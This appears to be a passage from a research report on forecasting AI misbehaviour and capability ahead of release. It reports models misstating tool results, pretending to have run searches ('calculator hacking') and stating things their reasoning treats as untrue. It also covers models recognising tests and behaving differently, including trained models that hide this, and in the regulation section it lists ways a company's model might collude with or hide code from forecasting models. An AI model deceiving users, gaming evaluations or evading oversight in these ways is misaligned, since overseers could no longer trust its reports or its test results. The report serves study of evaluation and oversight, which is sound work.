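Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, it could be compared with the older difficult-prompt tests in 13 cases where a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Simulation got the direction right in 12 cases, and the difficult-prompt tests in 7. Three of the difficult-prompt tests' six failures concerned extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the tests predicted no change. Without that category, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult-prompt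 tests in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation did no better than the difficult-prompt tests (8 right against 9).

The forecast rates were mostly within two to five times the real ones. These examples from GPT-5.4 show how much the quality varied:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
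| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, was 21 times more common than forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was wrong by a factor of about three.

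Across all 20 behaviours, simulation was no better than that assumption. The preregistered hypothesis was that simulation would be better, but the test gave p = 0.66, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and the large success on tool results almost exactly offset the large failure on untrue statements. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

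Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes the previous rate hard to beat as a forecast. Simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is a fair explanation, but a company deciding whether to believe a forecast of change can't tell which group a behaviour belongs to until after release.

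The timing also weakens the result. Only the team's first forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026 before GPT-5.4 came out, would have been available to a company deciding whether to release it. These beat neither simpler method at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.64 against the previous rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the team made the simulation more realistic, and the new forecasts it registered on 20 April did better (p = 0.20 and 0.006). The team then found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting them changed the p-values to 0.66 and 0.047. Because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, the team doesn't treat the 0.047 as confirmation.

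The published rates also allow a rough check of how well the forecasts would have worked as triggers for tighter oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI would tolerate up to 30 cases of any behaviour per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 exceeded that limit in use for 10 of the 20 behaviours. A cautious company might allow for a fivefold error and tighten oversight when the forecast reaches 6 per 100,000.

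| Trigger | Real excesses caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast above 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Forecast above 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Previous model's rate above 30 | 7 | 1 |
| Previous model's rate above 6 | 10 | 7 |

The two methods do about equally well on this measure, because a behaviour that was common in the last model is usually common in the next. The simulation is worth running mainly when a release makes a behaviour much more common, as happened when false reports about tools tripled. A real company would set a different limit for each behaviour, such as a stricter one for sexual content involving children than for needless questions, and that could change the comparison.

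### Where the errors came from

To explain the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations that its own users had started. Because the model and the conversations both matched real use, any remaining gap from the real rates must come from the simulated environment. The researchers then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in the older conversations to measure how much error came from using old conversations.

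The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that produced their test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since removed. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but a diagnosis made after the outcomes were known is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

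Forecasts will still have some error even with perfect software, because users change. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and other settings during those weeks, so not all the variation came from users. A forecast that was accurate in the week of release can therefore become inaccurate while the model stays the same.

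The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The study left out the following:

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
- temporary chats and conversations with attached files
- business accounts, and other companies' software that calls the models directly
- OpenAI's own staff, and Codex, its coding agent

Some of the most serious misuse could well be in the excluded traffic, since a person with something to hide has reason to choose a temporary chat. Agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) run mostly through Codex and direct connections, so the main results provide little evidence about them.

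Agents are hard to simulate because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and network services that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict, as happened when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

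They tried this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. A judge model had to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra material and 49.5 per cent with it, which is close to guessing. The simulation therefore looks realistic, but realistic sessions can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions, the rates were similar to the real ones. The study also forecasts GPT-5.5's behaviour in these sessions, but does not compare the forecasts with what GPT-5.5 later did.

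### When a model recognises the test

Another reason to replay real conversations is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, developers will underestimate the danger no matter how many test prompts they run.

Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of this in GPT-5.2. They showed each conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

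| Type of conversation | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, made most of the tests recognisable as tests. The 26.8 per cent comes almost entirely from one large set of tests about sabotaging safety research. In several of the smaller sets, GPT-5.2 never mentioned a test.

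Simulated conversations evidently look real to GPT-5.2. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, while in a real forecast the candidate continues conversations begun by an older model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model had written the replies explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like other models judged real conversations to be. Regenerating up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the effect. The older model's replies might therefore give a candidate a clue that it is being tested, which OpenAI's comparison could not have detected.

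The same study, which involved researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. Given one example of each, a model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 76 to 89 per cent of the time. The newest model in each company's family did best. Because the models were asked directly, these figures do not show that a model identifies tests unprompted, or that it changes its behaviour when it does.

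The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being in a test, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave when tempted. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK institute in which newer open models mentioned tests more often, which made them look safer than they were. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five differed by more than 1 per cent in how readily they complied with requests across the contexts compared.

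When a model recognises a test, it may behave worse than it would in use, so the test can raise a false alarm as well as miss a problem. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) raised and lowered test awareness inside several open models and found that the effect on safety differed from one model to another. Part of this difference may come from what a model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

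Developers mostly track evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, and this count is becoming less useful. When the UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned tests in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent for its predecessor. But when the testers asked it afterwards, it identified tests more often than its predecessor had. Sources disagree on the size of that increase. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports a rise from 72 to 80 per cent, while *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent.

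Researchers have therefore tried to detect a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that internal activity differed between tests and real use in all six open models it examined, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The difference barely helped predict whether a model would mention a test in response to a given prompt. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model talked about tests so often.

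Such detectors are hard to check, because nobody knows for certain when a model has silently recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this in November 2026 by training a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried three families of detectors that had no information about the sign, and none could reliably predict when it would appear. This was a fairly easy trial, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, had trained models to write code slightly differently in tests. When they removed every mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its behaviour in tests still differed from its behaviour in deployment-like tasks by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points.

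Both experiments used models that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests, so they don't show how often ordinary models do this, but they show that a developer can't trust test results just because the model doesn't mention being tested. Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem for ordinary chat, because it removes most of the cues a model could use to recognize a test. It works poorly for testing whether a model would help build a weapon or sabotage its developer's research, because very few real conversations give the model a chance to do either.

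### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

As the 3/n bound implies, a simulation of a million conversations with no failures is little evidence against a failure that happens once in ten million. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such rare failures by extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to producing a harmful answer.

The highest probability of a harmful answer rises with the number of prompts because a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually effective one. According to the statistics of extreme values, under fairly general conditions this rise should follow a simple rule:

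−ln p = c × n^(−k),

where p is the highest probability to expect among n prompts. The researchers estimate the constants c and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion every time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

If the worst of 100 test prompts has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance, then −ln p, where p is that chance, has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 3.1 for 10,000 prompts, which is a chance of about 4.6 per cent, and the chance for 100,000 will be about 13 per cent. The developer can infer from these tests that some user will probably find a fairly reliable way to extract the answer, although no test prompt worked more than 1 per cent of the time.

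Across all the settings involving dangerous chemical and biological information, 72 per cent of the forecasts of this highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the other forecasts must have been much further off, mostly where the true probability was tiny. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the most dangerous. Underestimating less often is an important advantage for a safety trigger, because an underestimate leads to a missed danger.

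Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and forecasts for a popular service would require a much larger factor. Their prompts also came mostly from an AI model imitating attackers, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

Later work has made rare failures easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. It samples from this version, then adjusts the count by how much less likely the original model was to write each answer. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail.

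*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events without access to a model's internals. It approaches a rare event through a series of less extreme ones. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and so on, then six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Each step only requires measuring a one-in-ten chance. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive answers.

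Eshra and colleagues, however, used strings of word fragments generated from another model's vocabulary as prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Rare-event methods have made it much easier to calculate a tiny probability for a given set of prompts, but developers still need a set that resembles what real users and attackers will send.

### What outside evaluators can do

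The best forecasts depend on private conversations that only the developer has. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), independent researchers and users can usually only send prompts and read the answers, while trusted third parties and regulators may get documents or partial access.

OpenAI therefore tested whether public conversations could be used instead. WildChat is a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to the models. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The average error against real ChatGPT rates was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64 per cent of the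 time, slightly better than chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. But the errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work were about 37 times larger than for the others. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting.

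Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to recognise dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled for one of them, concealing uncertainty.

Outsiders may find the method more useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that both covered, their ranking almost perfectly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults. If the second explanation is correct, the agreement is weak evidence about catastrophic risks. The judge may also have favoured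 OpenAI's models, and the only check for this used another OpenAI model.

An outside group could repeat this comparison today on a publicly available model without the developer's permission. The group would need early access to do it before release, when the result could still delay the launch. To check its forecasts, it would also need the developer to publish how often each behaviour occurred in use.

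### Which dangers a forecast can cover

These methods work best for behaviour that is frequent, appears in a single reply, and already has a definition and a grader. A company could reasonably delay a release or add a filter if a simulation showed that the model's false reports about tools had tripled. A wrong forecast of such behaviour is usually tolerable because monitoring would soon reveal the true rate, and the company could respond before much of the harm occurred.

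The forecasts are weakest for the failures where tightening oversight early would help most. A single rare failure might be catastrophic, and simulation will probably not include it. An agent can also do damage through a long series of actions, and none of the work described here has yet published a scored forecast of such damage. A simulation that finds no problems is therefore a poor reason to relax access limits or human approval where either kind of failure is possible.

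It is harder to judge whether tests predict new kinds of misbehaviour, because the evidence is mainly one case. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking if they had run it before GPT-5.1's release. Their later audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but they assumed that it would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Even on that assumption, it could reliably find only behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000. On a service with 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 3,000 times a day.

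Old conversations also contain only the requests that people thought worth making to an older model. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, users will bring it tasks that are not in the sample, and replaying old conversations won't show how it handles them. To prepare for those uses, a developer has to forecast the new capability.

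## How reliable are forecasts of AI capability?

Checkable predictions of AI capability come from expert panels, analysts who extend past trends, and the companies building the next models. These forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Models have tended to reach high test scores sooner than experts expected, but in a large laboratory trial they helped people much less than forecasters had predicted.

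### Expert panels

In a 2025 study, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This test asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most expected a model to do it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

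A company that had timed its safeguards by the panel's forecast would have introduced them about five years late. Part of the error was that participants underestimated what models could already do, which the institute learned by running the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Regular testing can correct this kind of error much more easily than better forecasting can.

The opposite miss came later in 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three of the most important tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues,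 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, there were roughly five successes without AI and four with it. Numbers that small can't rule out a modest benefit, but they are hard to reconcile with a true success rate of 27 per cent. The results also apply only to models from the summer of 2025. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, though the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

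Both results can be right, because answering written questions is very different from doing laboratory work. Parry and colleagues mention that models have generally outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks, so the early virology result fits a broader pattern. A company using expert panels should therefore expect misses when the trigger is a test score, and may get false alarms when the trigger is a prediction of what users will be able to do.

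### Extending a trend

The most widely used trend comes from METR, which measures a model's ability as a time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks took the people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50 per cent success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, and the model usually finishes in much less than two hours. The people METR times are also new to the project and slower than its regular staff.

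In March 2025, METR researchers estimated that leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though growth may have been faster in 2024. The table below projects it forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, assuming it keeps doubling every seven months.

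| Model and date | Horizon at the seven-month rate | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 | 5 to 7 hours | About a working week |

The last estimate uses a revised set of tasks and comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. It also gives the latest doubling time, about 3.6 months. A company that had planned on the seven-month doubling time would have expected a model that could do twelve-hour tasks in about May 2027, 15 months after one arrived.

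A forecast based only on recent data would have been more accurate. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on its earlier tasks. The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, and 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. Extending the 89-day rate from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 50 hours after ten months, fairly close to the working week that Faisal reports.

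But people who expect an acceleration can also overshoot. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025 up to then, which was faster than before but without large jumps.

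Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, may have forecast too low and then too high within a year. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed over 100 hours. November's estimate of a working week, if that means 40 hours, is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess, with a few weeks of the year left. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

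### What the uncertainty intervals mean

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR says its intervals reflect how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. This interval was wide because the set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks in a test, it is hard to tell how much more it could do.

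Converting the interval into calendar time shows how early or late a trigger could be. Suppose a company's safeguards are due when a model reaches a 12-hour horizon, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a model measured at 12 hours has a true horizon of 5.3 hours, the company is acting about four months early, but if the true horizon is 66 hours, it is nearly nine months late.

In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used models' scores on other tests to predict a time horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The relationship between those scores and time horizons fitted 14 recent models very closely. A month later, on the day it added its estimate for an early version of Mythos, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Those tasks could therefore hardly show whether the prediction was about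 right or far too low.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, because the ratios between horizons stay the same, but it could still shift the date at which a model crosses a fixed threshold by about four months at the current rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

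A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for models, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that took 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured while models were improving over the easier range could make later progress look more certain than it was.

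METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Still, the grades had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

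The gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work may be enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on internal model use at OpenAI and Google with the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. A reconstruction of METR's trend gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work. The comparison is shaky because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from another index of capability and some of the tasks that staff set may have been impossible. But even if the ratio is several times too high, a company shouldn't use the benchmark trend alone to predict when AI will automate its research. The trend is probably a better guide to cyberattacks, where the model can often check whether an attempt has worked.

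### Companies' warnings about their own models

OpenAI has twice warned publicly that coming models might reach High, the lower of its two danger levels. On 18 June 2025 it said it expected coming models to reach High in biology, and 29 days later it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in that area. On 10 December 2025 it said it was planning as though new models could reach High in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). It released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, 57 days later.

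OpenAI's two forecasts were borne out quickly, whereas an expert panel's was off by five years. But they are better evidence that OpenAI could predict its own decisions than that it could predict its models' capabilities, because OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the tests and decided the outcomes. It made both classifications as a precaution, saying that it lacked definitive proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Neither warning gave a probability or a deadline, so it would have been hard to show that either was wrong.

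An AI company has much better information than outsiders. It can test a model that is still in training, and it knows how much computing power the next one will get and what its staff already use AI for. But if it waits to give a warning until it has tested a nearly finished model, it can give only a few weeks' notice. That may be enough time to switch on a filter that engineers have already built, but it is far too little for a government that would need two years to pass a law.

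Companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast their own models' capabilities, even if they have better information. A warning can delay a product, frighten customers or invite regulation, so companies have reasons to keep quiet. It can also impress investors or help to sell a safety product. In its December notice, OpenAI described work to make its models better at defending computer systems and announced an advisory group of security specialists. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that companies always understate the danger or always exaggerate it.

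Outsiders often can't check the evidence behind a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Cotra (2026), who had seen only the redacted version, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for accelerated AI research. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

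Dated forecasts that an outsider can score would be a partial remedy. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy, requires the developer to tell an outside auditor every three to six months when it expects its models to cross the policy's thresholds. Once its models are near the frontier, the developer must also argue, before training a larger one, that the new model won't cross a threshold that lacks safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. After a few years the auditor would know whether the developer's forecasts tended to be early or late, even if the public never saw the data behind them.

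### Predicting a capability is not predicting harm

The median expert in the biological-risk study also put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent for 2028, and at 1.5 per cent if AI had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI has since matched them, but the risk is not necessarily 1.5 per cent now. Experts who thought such a score was years away may have been judging the risk in a world where AI had also advanced in many other ways.

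A later survey suggests that people did not simply adopt the higher figure once the condition was met. The 77 forecasters in the Active Site study gave their estimates after o3's result, and their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the panels were different and the later survey's definition also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. When 65 of the 77 learned how little the models had helped the novices, their median fell to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change them.

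The two panels' forecasts were much closer for a more direct sign of danger. In the first study, the median forecast of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In the second, it was 1.3 per cent if half the novices in a future trial completed the core tasks. Despite its cost, a laboratory trial appears to be a better trigger than a score on written questions.

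Experts also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their estimate fell from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent if the most capable models' weights stayed private, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At the study's minimum of 100,000 deaths, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. In the cost rule, these safeguards would have an e of about 0.68, but an AI company can't achieve all of that alone because part of it depends on legislation and other developers.

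Nobody will be able to check these figures for a long time. The probability of a year without an epidemic is 99.7 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and 98.5 per cent if the risk is 1.5 per cent. Each such year therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.012, and it would take almost 250 of them to favour it by 20 to 1. A company can score its capability forecasts within months, but it has to rely on the reasoning behind its forecasts of harm.

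### Regulating by conditional forecast

Abaluck wants regulators to act on forecasts of harm anyway. Abaluck argues that an achieved capability can be a poor proxy for danger, or can show up in tests only after a model has made some other dangerous advance that nobody measured. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, still favours capability thresholds but accepts that the tests behind them are under strain. Painter's *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) describes months of work on research tasks that take people eight hours, on which models already did about as well as people do in the first two hours. As alternatives, Painter suggests triggers based on how much people use a model or on incident reports.

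A government agency or its contractor would run forecasting models from several developers. Each forecast would assume that the company went ahead with its plans. Human superforecasters would supplement the models until the models had proved as accurate. On public forecasting questions, the best models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public and still less accurate than superforecasters, but the models used for oversight would have inside information.

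Every question would have to be precise enough for a betting market. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 to all developers before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is that access to the model contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. Such events are too rare to test the forecasters' accuracy, so the forecasters would also predict more common outcomes, such as release dates, an unreleased model's test results and minor security incidents. A high predicted probability of disaster would lead to a pause and an extensive human audit.

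Abaluck considers several ways of gaming the system:

- *A company hides information.* Regular audits would check that the forecasters had received everything. Wilful concealment could bring fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges.
- *A company's model colludes with a forecasting model.* The agency would use a variety of forecasters, keep their identities secret and respond harshly to any communication it detected.
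- *A company's model hides code from the forecasters.* Abaluck concedes that nobody can entirely prevent this. The forecasters should allow for it in their estimates, and a model caught doing it would face tighter oversight.
- *A developer uses a forecasting model to steal a rival's secrets.* The forecasters would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator.

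If companies responded by becoming more careful, Abaluck would count that as the policy working.

The replies on secrecy and concealment are reasonable, but scoring is a harder problem. Forecasters are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability of a disaster is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the tenfold error worsens the expected score by only 0.000081. The Brier scores of two ordinary models in Abaluck's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differ by 0.015, nearly 200 times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on release dates and test scores and still misjudge the probability of a disaster by enough to change a decision about oversight.

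The policy would also remove some of the evidence needed to judge it. If a high forecast stops GPT-7's release, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, because it was conditional on the release. Regulators would see outcomes mainly for releases that the forecasters had considered safe, so they would discover misses but not false alarms. They could recover some of the missing evidence by asking the same forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial of the halted model. The trial would show what the model could help people do without requiring its release.

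## Cases in which companies tightened oversight before harm

AI companies have tightened oversight several times because of a test result. As with Abaluck's forecasts, nobody sees what a model would have done if the company had not held it back. Companies also choose which cases to announce, so if one saw a worrying result and did nothing, outsiders would probably hear about it only after something had gone wrong. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often companies ignore warnings, but they show what kind of signal has been enough to make a company act.

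| Case | Signal and confidence | Measure | Delay or restriction | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it would help novices make weapons | Filters and tighter security | The model launched with the safeguards on | Still ambiguous nine months later |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic had seen it find and exploit serious software flaws | Access for about 50 organisations | Nine weeks until a public version with filters | Outside tests confirmed a jump in exploiting flaws, but not clearly in finding them |
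| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Stricter security, and a pause in work that did not meet it | Several weeks, then limits on advanced cyber work | OpenAI confirmed the level after 25 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards | OpenAI shelved it | No October release | A later version came out in November |

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

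Anthropic's original policy arranged its safeguards in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all the company's models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 was for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining or using such weapons. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it explained that the policy also required this tier if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below that capability threshold.

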